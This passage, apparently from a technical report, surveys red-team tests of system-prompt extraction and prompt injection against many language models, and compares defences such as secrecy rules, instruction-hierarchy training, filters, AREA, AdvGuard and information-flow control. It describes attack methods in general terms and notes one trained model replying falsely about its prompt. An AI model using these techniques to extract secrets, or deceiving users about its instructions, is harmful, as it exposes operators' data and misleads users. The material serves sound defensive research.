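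It is sensible to start testing with published collections of attacks. Raccoon's catalogue covers system prompts, and the benchmarks by Qi and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues cover retrieved documents. But fixed collections become outdated quickly, partly because developers train their models against known attacks, so a good score on last year's collection may reflect only that training. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that one technique worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

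The second round needs an attacker that adapts to each reply. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran automated jailbreaks against two Claude models, using 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed attacks that disguised the request had almost stopped working, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining successes. The study didn't cover extraction, but Deep and colleagues' attacker also needed many rounds of adapting to extract credentials from a protected prompt. The tester should also send each query several times, each in a new conversation.

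An assistant that refuses everything would pass all of these tests, so the tester has to include ordinary customers' questions. OpenAI ran a similar check when it trained an experimental version of GPT-5 mini to rank instructions more reliably. The model's score for following the developer when a user disagreed rose from 0.83 to 0.95. Its score on one test of needless refusals barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.90, but its win rate in chat against an older model, o1, fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

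### Scoring the answers

A canary is either in the answer or not. To score the recovery of real text, the tester has to choose a measure, and each one can mislead:

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether the extracted text is identical to the original | One changed word counts as a complete failure |
| Substring match | Whether the original, or a chosen part of it, appears anywhere in the answer | A search for "£40" misses "forty pounds" |
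| Word overlap | How many words the two texts share, often in the same order | A few different words can reverse the meaning |
| Semantic similarity | How close the two texts' embeddings are | Texts on the same subject score high even when they disagree |
| Structural keyword matching | The share of the original's key terms that appear in the extracted text | Invented additions cost nothing |

Li and colleagues, who developed ExtraHerO, show with an example how badly word overlap can misjudge an extraction. The original instruction tells an agent to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarize the scheduled events. One supposed extraction repeats the sentence but tells the agent to refuse to do each of these things. Another gives the right instruction in a structured format and different words, with "future appointments" instead of "upcoming meetings".

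ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If the series has L words and the texts have m and n words, then

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

The original has 22 words, if "user's" counts as two, and the version with the opposite meaning has 28. They share 21 words in the same order, so the score is 2 × 21 / (22 + 28), or 84 out of 100. The faithful rewording scores 27. BERTScore, which compares embeddings of individual words, also scores the opposite version higher, at 97 to 87.

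Li and colleagues propose structural keyword matching, which counts only the terms that matter in the original prompt, so phrases like "you are" and "please" don't inflate the score. It wouldn't necessarily solve the calendar problem, because the version with the opposite meaning still contains "calendar", "upcoming meetings" and "summary".

Semantic similarity can give nearly equal scores to texts that a human reader would find very different. One of Li and colleagues' test prompts described a warehouse assistant that checked stock, predicted demand when fewer than 10 units were left, and reordered if demand looked high. ExtraHerO recovered all of these rules and scored 85 for similarity. A handwritten attack scored 83, although it returned only an empty stock report and a request for a product number, which revealed the format of the assistant's answers but none of its rules. ExtraHerO's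 output also got full marks for keywords, even though it included duties, such as regulatory compliance, that weren't in the original prompt.

The retailer should list the facts it wants to protect and check, for each one, whether someone who read the answers would now know it. A language model can do most of this checking. The red-team study of the Claude models had three models re-judge every apparent success and took the majority view. A person should still read a sample of the answers, including some that were judged to reveal nothing.

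### Checking an extraction without the original

Sometimes the tester doesn't have the original text. The retailer might rent a complete assistant from a vendor that won't share the prompt, but still want to know what the assistant reveals.

Zheng and colleagues faced this problem with most of the 41 models they attacked with JustAsk, so they relied on agreement between answers. They measured how similar the answers were when they repeated one approach and when they used different approaches. If the average of the two scores reached 0.7, they counted the extraction as a success.

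Agreement proves little on its own, because a model with no hidden prompt may describe its training the same way each time. Some of the 41 models may have done this. Twenty-nine of them were open models or community variants of open models, and a host that runs an open model for paying developers has little reason to add secret instructions. Yet Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft, scored 0.849 for agreement, slightly above GPT-5.2 Codex at 0.828.

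The best evidence on the other side comes from Claude Code, whose hidden instructions other people had already recovered from the software that users install on their computers. JustAsk's version of one subagent's prompt had a similarity of 0.94 to that text, and both contained the same ban on creating, changing or deleting files. In separate tests with known prompts, Zheng and colleagues found that agreement and accuracy rose together, with a correlation of 0.94.

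So agreement can indicate a genuine extraction. But both checks used systems that had a prompt, so they don't show how often the method would accept a prompt that doesn't exist. To measure this, Zheng and colleagues would have needed to run JustAsk on models they knew had an empty system prompt. They acknowledge that their score measures agreement, not accuracy, when the original prompt is unknown.

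The retailer can run this control easily if it knows which model the vendor uses. It asks that model the same questions with no system prompt and discards anything that appears in both sets of answers. Specific details that remain, such as the name of a tool or an odd spending limit, are much better evidence of a hidden prompt than general statements about being helpful.

### Nevan: one secret in 363 models

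Testers who plant a secret in the system prompt know exactly what text to look for in the model's output. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, used this method on almost every text model available through OpenRouter on 6 October 2026. Their project, Nevan, gave each model a system prompt containing the same random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and supervised by a researcher, then tried to get the model to reveal the code through conversation. Software hid the code from the agent and reported only whether the agent had succeeded.

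Of the 363 models, 296 (about 82%) revealed the code at least once. Another 50 did not, and the researchers couldn't test the remaining 17, for example because they produced only audio. Leaving those out raises the share to 86%. The results for some well-known developers were:

| Developer | Revealed the code | Did not reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.8, Sonnet 4 to 5, Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5 and 5.1 |
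| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 to 3.8 Flash |
| xAI | Grok 4.3, Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6, Grok 4.7 |
| DeepSeek | All tested models, including V4 Pro | None |
| Moonshot | All tested models, including Kimi K3 | None |

The newest models from the four American developers all kept the code secret, which fits the companies' reports of better training against such attacks. But newer models didn't always do better than older ones. GPT-5 kept the code secret, while three later versions revealed it. Hermes 3 405B, an open model from 2024, also kept it secret, but its successor, Hermes 4, did not.

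Some of this irregularity may be due to chance. Serpa and colleagues stopped testing each model once it had leaked, so they made few attempts on the easy models and many on the difficult ones. They didn't repeat attempts systematically or calculate confidence intervals. The 82% is the share of models that leaked at least once, so a model that leaked on one attempt in a hundred counts the same as one that leaked every time.

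Techniques prepared in advance got the code from 234 models. Reading the research literature added two, and the agent then ran alone for about five and a half hours and added 59. After that, the researcher steered the agent through roughly 2,700 more conversations, which added only one. A tester who stopped after the prepared techniques would have missed about a fifth of the models that eventually leaked. Successful attempts often involved a language other than English, so a list of attacks in English alone is too narrow. Most of those attempts were in French, but the researchers tried French first, so they can't say whether it works better than other languages.

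The code had no meaning, and the prompt didn't present it as a password or a customer's record. Models might protect recognizably sensitive information more carefully, and Serpa and colleagues don't claim that models would leak it. The scoring, however, understates leakage because it counted only the complete code and ignored partial or disguised leaks.

### Six thousand emails to one agent

Claude Opus 4.6 revealed the code in Nevan, but an agent running on the same model had withstood a public test earlier in the year. In February 2026 the programmer Fernando Irarrázaval gave the agent an email address and about 15 lines of security rules. He posted the address on the forum Hacker News and invited readers to make the agent reveal the contents of a file called secrets.env. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, reported in June that about 2,000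 people had made around 6,000 attempts, all of which failed.

After the first 4,000 emails, Irarrázaval (2026) concluded in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* that simple instructions had been enough. The same account describes several reasons for caution. Most people sent a single message instead of holding a conversation. After a few hundred attacks, the agent began skipping emails that resembled earlier attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. At around email 500, the agent noted in its memory that the volume suggested an organized security exercise. Later senders were therefore attacking an agent that expected attacks, whereas a lone attacker would normally face one that did not.

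The two tests also gave attackers different access. In Nevan, the code was in the system prompt, and the attacker talked to the model directly and could adjust to its replies. In the email challenge, the secret was in a separate file, and most attackers learned little from one attempt that could help with the next.

Opus 4.6's results vary just as much in its developer's own tests. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that all 200 prompt injection attempts against the model failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. A result from one setting is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will perform in another, so the retailer has to test the assistant it plans to release.

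### What recent system cards measure

Developers publish a system card with each major model. These reports on safety tests mostly cover jailbreaks and prompt injection. The robustness section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no separate figure for system prompt extraction.

The nearest measure tests whether users can override the developer's instructions. GPT-6 Astra failed on 0.01% of these attacks, and according to TechRepublic, GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on about 0.05%. If each attempt independently had a 0.01% chance of success, an automated attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 7,000 attempts. The 0.01% figure comes from attacks by GPT-Red, the automated attacker family that OpenAI uses in training, so an unfamiliar attacker might do better.

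OpenAI had the security firm Gray Swan run 1,810 selected attacks that hid instructions in emails, web pages and other outside material, and some of these attacks aimed to steal data. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on a similar external benchmark. These results help a developer choose between models, but they don't measure how well any of them would protect the retailer's £40 limit.

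### How much a clean result proves

Gray Swan's figure depends on the number of attempts because an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 5% chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A tester who tries only once has a 95% chance of seeing no leak.

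Real attempts aren't independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for strong prompt injections against that model, which can be compared with the formula:

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

This is probably because some scenarios are much harder than others, and a model that reliably resists one will usually still resist it on the hundredth attempt. The formula can therefore overstate an attacker's chances over many attempts. A tester who wants to know what 100 attempts would achieve should run all 100 rather than extrapolate from the average success rate of a single attempt.

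When every attempt fails, the same formula gives an upper limit on p. For the email challenge, the limit is the value at which 6,000 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^6,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.05%

Dividing 3 by the number of failures gives almost the same answer. If the true chance of success were higher than 0.05%, such a long run of failures would be surprising. This limit applies only to attempts of the same kind, meaning emails from similar people to that agent under those rules. It does not cover a patient attacker in a long conversation or an optimized query. The 6,000 attempts were also not all independent, since one person sent 20 variations in four minutes. If each of the 2,000 people counts as one trial, the limit rises to 0.15%.

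The retailer can use this calculation to decide how long to test. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that an attacker with 20 attempts has no more than a 5% chance of learning the limit. Each attempt must then have at most a 0.26% chance of revealing the limit, and showing this requires about 1,170 independent attempts without a leak. If there are leaks, the retailer should report a range instead of a single rate. For example, three leaks in 100 independent attempts are compatible with a true rate from 0.6% to 8.5%.

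The report should state these numbers together with the secret, the attacker's access, the kinds of attack, the scoring rule, the exact model version and the date. The retailer will need to repeat the test whenever its provider changes the model, even if the new one is supposed to be better. An assistant that passed with GPT-5 could have started leaking after an upgrade to GPT-5.1.

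## Choosing defences and what they cost

If tests show that its assistant leaks, the bicycle retailer's best remedy is to take the secret out of the context. For text the model needs, the choice of defence depends first on the retailer's access to the model. The retailer rents its model, so it can write instructions, check answers and monitor incoming messages, but it can't retrain the model or change how the model processes a prompt. Similarity thresholds for document search and noise in embeddings don't protect a system prompt.

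### LeakBench: seven defences compared

Yang and colleagues, who surveyed 1,200 applications, also built a benchmark called LeakBench to compare defences. It contains 50 system prompts from public collections, 200 extraction queries for each of three open models, and about 100 ordinary questions per prompt. GPT-4.1 scored how much of the prompt each attack revealed and how useful the ordinary answers were, both from 1 to 10.

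The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last two rows are for a plain secrecy instruction and AREA, the researchers' own defence, which they tested the same way as the other seven.

| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Usefulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words inserted around the prompt | 6.02 | 7.13 |
| Long meaningless text before the prompt | 5.63 | 7.42 |
| A decoy prompt for attackers to find | 6.20 | 7.21 |
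| A limit on how much the model may quote | 7.09 | 7.59 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| Prompt obfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 |
| Plain secrecy instruction | 6.14 | 7.64 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 |

Apart from AREA, the defences that kept answers useful leaked heavily, and the two that stopped most leaks made the answers much worse. The table has no row for an unprotected prompt, so it can't show how much the weaker defences helped.

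### Instructions not to reveal the prompt

Most builders start by adding a sentence that tells the model to keep its instructions confidential. This needs no special access and has little effect on ordinary answers.

Zheng and colleagues, who developed JustAsk, measured how well secrecy rules protected the prompts of four models whose system prompts were known. They compared a prompt with no secrecy rule, one with a plain rule, and one with a long rule that described known types of attack and how to respond to them. The scores measure how similar the extracted text was to the real prompt.

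| Model | No rule | Plain rule | Rule describing attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The plain rule reduced the average score by 6.0% and the longer one by 18.4%. Claude did slightly worse with the plain rule than with none, though a difference of 0.016 may be due to chance. Because the score compares embeddings, the percentages don't measure the share of secrets each rule protected. Zheng and colleagues didn't check whether the longer rule made the models refuse harmless questions.

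The wording of secrecy rules can also affect leakage. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) found that rewriting the rules as explicit, ranked constraints cut leakage in most of seven models, but only a little in Llama 3 8B. Fairoze and colleagues, however, found that an emphatic policy made a secret number easier to infer from Claude's answers. A short, calm rule is worth including because it takes almost no effort to add, but the retailer shouldn't count on it to protect the £40 limit.

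### Training models to rank instructions

A model's developer can train it to give a secrecy rule more weight than a customer's request. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to do this. In the training examples, the model followed user instructions that were compatible with the developer's and ignored or refused those that conflicted.

For system prompts, the researchers trained the model to refuse requests for the text but to answer basic questions about it, such as whether the assistant could browse the web. They report that resistance to system prompt extraction improved by 63%. The model also protected passwords better, although the training included no attempts to extract them. Describing the ranking in the system prompt worked much less well than training.

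The model became more likely to refuse harmless questions about its system prompt. Some training examples also taught it to answer as if it couldn't see the prompt. In one, a user asks about the first message in the chat and the model replies that the user's question is the first message. This protects the prompt with a false statement, which some companies won't want from a customer-service assistant.

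OpenAI's current ranking puts system messages first, then those from the developer, the user and tools. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it as a procedure that starts with every possible answer and works down the ranks:

new allowed set = old allowed set ∩ answers that satisfy the next instruction

If no answer satisfies both a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked instruction, the model ignores the lower-ranked one. For example, a retailer might forbid its assistant to disclose the £40 limit. If a customer asks for a reply in French, the assistant should reply in French, since it can do that without disclosing the limit. But if the customer asks what the limit is, the assistant should follow the retailer's rule and not disclose it.

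Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 mini on such conflicts. A second model wrote attacks during training and revised them when they failed, and a short program checked whether each answer had broken the rule. Across 16 tests, the average share of answers that followed the ranking rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

A model can score well on secrecy by refusing anything that mentions a password, so the researchers included harmless requests that looked forbidden. Leaving these out raised the average score for respecting the ranking slightly further, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but made the assistant worse overall. The score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-related requests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

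*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) also changes the training data. It uses two conflicting text-processing instructions and runs each as a program to produce the preferred and rejected answers.

Normally only the model's developer can do this training, but a customer who rents a well-trained model benefits from it. The training doesn't guarantee protection. In *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*, a July 2024 post quoted by Willison, the security researcher Johann Rehberger concludes that system instructions are "still not a security boundary". Serpa and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that models still couldn't follow the ranking perfectly, although the newest models from four American developers had not revealed their test code. The results also depend on how an attack reaches the model. TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol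 failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks in OpenAI's tests but on 3.77% of those hidden in material such as emails and web pages.

### Filters and PromptKeeper

An output filter checks the answer before the customer sees it. The simplest kind compares the answer with the system prompt and removes copied text. The retailer can run one itself because it has both texts. However, customers may have to wait for the check to finish before they see any of the answer.

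*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* includes a test of such a filter. On Qwen2.5, it cut PLeak's rate of exact prompt recovery from 95% to 11%, and LeakAgent's from 95% to 19%. Much of the wording still got through, as both attacks scored 0.66 out of 1 for overlap with the real prompt. Filters that look for copied text also do little against SkillClone, which copies an assistant's behaviour from its ordinary answers.

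PromptKeeper looks for a statistical sign of leakage. It calculates how predictable the model found its own answer, using the average log-probability of the answer's n tokens:

score = (1/n) × (ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pn)

The software compares this score with the scores of ordinary answers. If the score falls too far outside their range, the software discards the answer and generates another with a dummy system prompt. This defence requires token probabilities and control over generation, which many rented services don't provide.

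Suppose ordinary answers score −1.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An answer that recites text already in the context might score −0.2, which is eight standard deviations from the average and easy to detect. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the same answer is only 1.6 standard deviations away, and a threshold that catches it will also catch many ordinary answers. Yang and colleagues blame such variation for PromptKeeper's poor usefulness score in LeakBench. At each false alarm, PromptKeeper replaces a normal answer with one written without the retailer's real instructions.

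The evidence on PromptKeeper's protection conflicts. It scored 5.85 for leakage on Llama 3.1 in LeakBench, but in the tests that included the copied-text filter, PLeak and LeakAgent recovered at most 1% of prompts word for word against PromptKeeper. Those tests used other models and measures, and their results don't include PromptKeeper's effect on ordinary answers.

Filters on incoming messages have a similar problem. DataSentinel, the prompt injection detector that flagged most of He and colleagues' harmless prompts, caught only 38.3% of LeakBench's extraction queries. Yang and colleagues explain that DataSentinel detects attempts to override the developer's instructions, and a request to disclose a prompt often doesn't try to override them.

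### Replacing the prompt with something unreadable

If the readable prompt isn't in the context, the model can't recite it. Before a model processes text, it turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. *Prompt obfuscation* replaces the prompt's vectors with ones that don't correspond to readable words. An optimizer adjusts these until the model's answers to sample questions match those it gave with the original prompt. SysVec is similar but inserts its vectors into the model's intermediate layers. ProxyPrompt substitutes an optimized prompt that conceals the original wording.

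The vector methods are practical mainly for companies that run their own models. On one high-end GPU, obfuscating a prompt for Llama 3.1 8B took about 39 minutes on average, and SysVec took about 30. The retailer would have to repeat the process whenever it changed its compensation limit.

Both methods reduced leakage almost to the minimum score of 1, but the assistant also lost some of its original behaviour. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to the limited set of sample questions used for training. If none of the questions mentions brakes, for example, the training does not check whether the assistant still follows the retailer's rule against advice on brake repairs. The researchers also tested obfuscation on three agents. It preserved the behaviour of one with a short persona, but not that of an agent with many rules or one that retrieved documents. The retailer's assistant resembles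 the last two because it has rules and retrieves documents.

Yang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why replacing a whole prompt takes longer than adding to one. If the replacement has to represent any one of N possible prompts, and each of its numbers can take v distinguishable values, then

numbers needed ≥ ln N / ln v

This limit is easy to meet. A 1,000-token prompt from a vocabulary of 128,000 has about 2^17,000 possible forms. Eight replacement vectors of 4,096 numbers together have 2^32,768, even if each number can take only two values. The lost behaviour is therefore better explained by a lack of varied training examples than by a lack of capacity.

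Even a perfect replacement would leave the £40 limit exposed, because customers could still infer it from the assistant's offers.

### Attention drift and AREA

Yang and colleagues also tried to find out why models disobey secrecy instructions. To choose each new token, a model assigns weights, called *attention*, to the tokens already in its context. The researchers measured what share of this attention went to the secrecy instruction:

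share = attention per instruction token / (attention per instruction token + attention per attack token)

The researchers tested 200,000 combinations of system prompt, attack and secrecy instruction on each of three open models. When an attack succeeded, the share tended to be lower, often from the first token of the answer. They call this *attention drift*.

They traced the difference through the calculation. A model first gives every token a score, then uses an exponential function to turn the scores into attention weights. Most scores were negative and contributed little. Attack tokens had slightly more non-negative scores, and those scores were slightly higher. The researchers derive an approximation for the ratio of attention on the attack to attention on the instruction:

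ratio ≈ e^(difference in mean score) × ratio of the numbers of non-negative scores

For Llama 3.1 8B, the two texts had mean non-negative scores of 0.727 and 0.631, and 3.58% and 3.31% of their tokens had such scores. If the texts are equally long, the formula gives a modest advantage of e^0.096 × 1.08, or about 1.2. These averages therefore don't explain the sharp separation the researchers describe. A few unusually high scores might, because the exponential function magnifies them most.

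Most of this evidence is correlational. A successful attack could draw attention away from the instruction, or some other feature of the attack could cause both the low attention and the leak. Measuring the first token makes it less likely that the shift happens just because the model has started reciting its prompt, but it doesn't rule out a common cause.

AREA provides a more direct test. It keeps the readable prompt and the secrecy instruction, then adds a few learned vectors after the instruction. The optimizer minimizes a weighted sum:

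loss = a × attention loss + b × refusal loss + c × change in ordinary answers

The attention loss falls when the model attends more to the secrecy instruction than to the user's message. The refusal loss falls when the model responds to attacks with a set refusal, and the last term keeps ordinary answers close to the originals. On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the attention loss increased leakage, and removing the refusal loss increased it more. Random vectors gave almost no protection.

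This is some evidence that attention plays a causal role, but it comes from one model. Training on the attention loss may also have changed other parts of the model's computation. A stronger test would change only the attention to the instruction and check whether the model stopped leaking.

AREA is useful even if the explanation is incomplete. It balanced secrecy and usefulness better than a plain secrecy instruction or SysVec on all three LeakBench models, and better than obfuscation on the two where the researchers could test obfuscation. That ranking depends on their choice to weight secrecy and usefulness equally. SysVec leaked slightly less, so a company that cared much more about secrecy might prefer it. AREA also needs separate training for each prompt, which took about nine minutes, and its normal form requires access to the model's input vectors.

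### Watching a whole conversation with AdvGuard

AdvGuard, published in October 2026, screens messages before they reach the model. A classifier first blocks obvious extraction attempts. The software then links each remaining message to the most similar earlier one in the same session. When a group of linked messages is unusually large or closely related, a second classifier uses the pattern of links to determine whether to block the session. This lets AdvGuard detect repeated rewordings of a request, even if each message looks harmless by itself.

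This defence needs only the incoming messages and a session identifier, so the retailer could use it with a rented model. In the tests, it added an average of 33 milliseconds per message.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* reports that AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of attack queries mixed with ordinary ones and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the ordinary ones. It caught every attack mixed into ordinary conversations, with a false alarm rate of 1.3% to 3.4%. The PLeak and LeakAgent attacks recovered at most 1% of prompts exactly with AdvGuard, compared with 73% to 95% without a defence.

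The mixed-query test favours AdvGuard. PLeak normally sends only its finished queries to the target, but in this test the researchers submitted every candidate from the search, so AdvGuard received queries that a real target would never receive. The leakage tests also used old or small models, including GPT-2.

AdvGuard doesn't cover attacks spread across several accounts, side channels, or instructions hidden in documents and tool results. The researchers tested it only in English. In very short sessions, it relies mostly on the first classifier, which caught only 69% of attacks on its own in the conversation tests.

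### When most alarms are false

A false-alarm rate of 3.4% sounds low, but attacks are rare. Suppose the retailer's assistant handles 100,000 sessions, 100 of them hostile, and the detector catches all 100. If it also flags 3.4% of the 99,900 honest sessions, it produces about 3,397 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

100 / (100 + 3,397) ≈ 2.9%

So the detector would flag about 34 honest customers for every attacker. In AdvGuard's mixed-query tests, one query in ten was hostile. At that ratio, about 77% of the alarms from a detector with the same error rates would be correct.

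The real figure could be worse, because AdvGuard's false-alarm rate was measured per message. If an honest session contains five messages, each with an independent 3.4% chance of a false alarm, about 16% of honest sessions would trigger at least one, and less than 1% of flagged sessions would be hostile. But AdvGuard's false-alarm rate was below 1% in most of the mixed-query tests. With a rate of 0.1% per session, half the alarms in the retailer's example would be real.

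The retailer should therefore measure false alarms on its own customers' conversations before it lets a detector block anyone. Until false alarms are very rare, it could use an alarm to trigger a closer check of the answers or to send a compensation request to an employee. A mistake would then delay a customer instead of ending the conversation.

### Why fixed attacks overstate protection

Most of the scores above come from attacks that the researchers had chosen before they added the defence. A real attacker can see how the defended assistant responds and try something else. If L(q) is the leakage caused by query q, the two situations measure different things:

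fixed test = average of L(q) over a prepared list

determined attacker = highest L(q) among all the queries the attacker can find

A defence can reduce the average success rate of attacks to almost zero and still leave one query that works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) that attackers who adapt to a model's responses can get past many published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

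Prompt extraction is harder to adapt because the attacker can't tell exactly how close an answer came to the hidden prompt. Yang and colleagues tested AREA against three attackers with different amounts of feedback. The first practised on known prompts, recovering nearly all of them, and then tried its best queries on unseen prompts, where AREA kept leakage low. The second judged its progress from the target's answers alone, and leakage rose slightly over time.

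For the third test, the researchers used the real prompt to select the most revealing of the second attacker's attempts. After about 450 queries, the similarity to the real prompt was around 0.67, compared with 0.13 for AREA in the fixed test. Most of the leaked text was a paraphrase. The retailer should test defences in this stricter way because it can compare answers with the real prompt, although an outsider couldn't. Giving less weight to ordinary answers in AREA's training restored some of the protection but made the model less useful.

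Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack GPT-5 mini before and after the instruction-ranking training, with bonuses for success. Not all the tasks involved secrets. The attackers could revise their messages as often as they liked. They succeeded at 36.2% of the tasks before the training, with an average of 33 attempts per task, and at 11.7% afterwards, with an average of 52. The training therefore reduced, but did not eliminate, successful attacks by people who adapted.

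An automated attacker that the researchers trained against the improved model also succeeded more often as training went on. Adding a second model to check the answers slowed the attacker's progress. With this check, the human attackers' success rate fell from 11.7% to 7.1%, or from about 31 tasks to 19, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance.

Extra safeguards like this one had added little to the improved model's protection against fixed attacks and made the model less capable. A company relying on that result would probably have left the check out.

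## Which confidentiality guarantees can be given

GPT-5 mini failed on 7.1% of the tasks that Guo and colleagues' paid attackers tried, even after extra training and with a second model checking its answers. This measured rate applies only to those attackers, that model and those tasks, whereas a guarantee covers every message anyone could send, as long as its assumptions hold.

The table lists the main promises from strongest to weakest, although the order of the middle ones depends on the numbers a vendor chooses.

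| Promise | What holds for every possible message |
|---|---|
| Absence | The answer does not depend on the secret |
| Flow control | Labelled text does not pass directly to someone who may not read it |
| Capacity limit | All the answers together carry at most a fixed number of bits about the secret |
| Differential privacy | The secret changes the probability of any answer by at most a fixed factor, apart from a small allowance for failure |
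| Measured rate | Nothing |

The table omits encryption because encryption protects against third parties, such as a thief or the company that runs the server, but not against the person who reads the answer.

### Leaving the secret out

The argument that one customer's conversation stays confidential from another applies to any secret, as long as nothing that computes the answer receives the secret or anything calculated from it. If the bicycle retailer removes the £40 limit from the prompt and has other software calculate each offer, no message can make the model recite the limit, but customers may still infer it from the offers, because the software calculates them from the limit.

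A permission check before retrieval keeps restricted documents out of the context. The software looks up who is logged in and searches only what that person may read, so a customer's question never retrieves the courier memo. This assumes that the login is genuine, that someone set the memo's permissions correctly, and that nobody pasted a summary of it into a public help page. The order also matters, because if the software fetched the five closest passages and then removed two, a customer who saw three sources could guess that the retailer was hiding something relevant.

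Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025), in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, note that Microsoft says its Copilot respects the user's permissions. EchoLeak worked within that rule, because the outsider's email made Copilot act with the victim's permissions. With a permission check, a hijacked assistant can therefore leak only what its user may read, but for a senior manager that could be nearly everything.

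Credentials can stay out of the context too. The order-lookup tool keeps its key on the retailer's server, the model sends only an order number, and the tool adds the key when it calls the order system. This guarantee assumes that the tool never returns the key, for instance in an error message, and that the model has no other tool that can read the file where the key is stored. It does not protect the data that the key gives access to. A customer who gets the model to look up a neighbour's order number will receive that order unless the tool checks who owns it.

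Separate contexts protect users from one another if the contexts share no memory, cache or batch computation through which text could leak, and if no bug in the server software mixes up the users' data.

### Tracking where text may flow

Sometimes an assistant legitimately needs the secret. The retailer's buyer may want help with the courier memo from an assistant that can also send emails. *Information-flow control* handles such cases by labelling data and restricting where it can go. A label can list the people who may read a text, and anything derived from two texts gets only the readers they have in common:

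readers(result) = readers(first text) ∩ readers(second text)

If everyone may read the delivery policy but only the buyer and the manager may read the memo, then only those two may read a draft based on both. Before the assistant sends an email, ordinary code checks the recipients against the draft's permitted readers, and nothing the model writes can change the result.

A second label records whether a text came from a trusted source, so that the code can block payments or file changes prompted by a stranger's email. But one untrusted email in the context makes everything afterwards untrusted. CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, two designs from 2025, address this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. The planning model sees only a placeholder, and a second model with no tools reads the contents. A plan in CaMeL can't depend on what the tools return, as Kolluri, Sharma and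 colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. FIDES lets the planning model open a placeholder, but the model's context then takes on the label of what it has read.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks for agents. An ordinary agent with no enforcement followed 152 injected instructions. With enforcement, no attack succeeded against any of the designs they tried. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without attacks.

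| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no enforcement | Ordinary agent, with enforcement | FIDES, with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The guarantee reduced the average task completion rate from about 84% to 50%. Many of the banking failures were intended, because those tasks required the agent to read a file and follow whatever instructions it contained.

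Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that this comparison is too harsh because companies usually require an unprotected agent to get a person's approval for anything consequential. With the model o3-mini, an agent that always asked could finish only 24.3% of tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. Their own version, Prudentia, which tells the planning model the rules in advance, reached 59.1%. The argument is fair for a company that reviews every action. But whenever a person approves an exception, the protection depends on that person's judgement, and people who see many requests start approving them without reading them.

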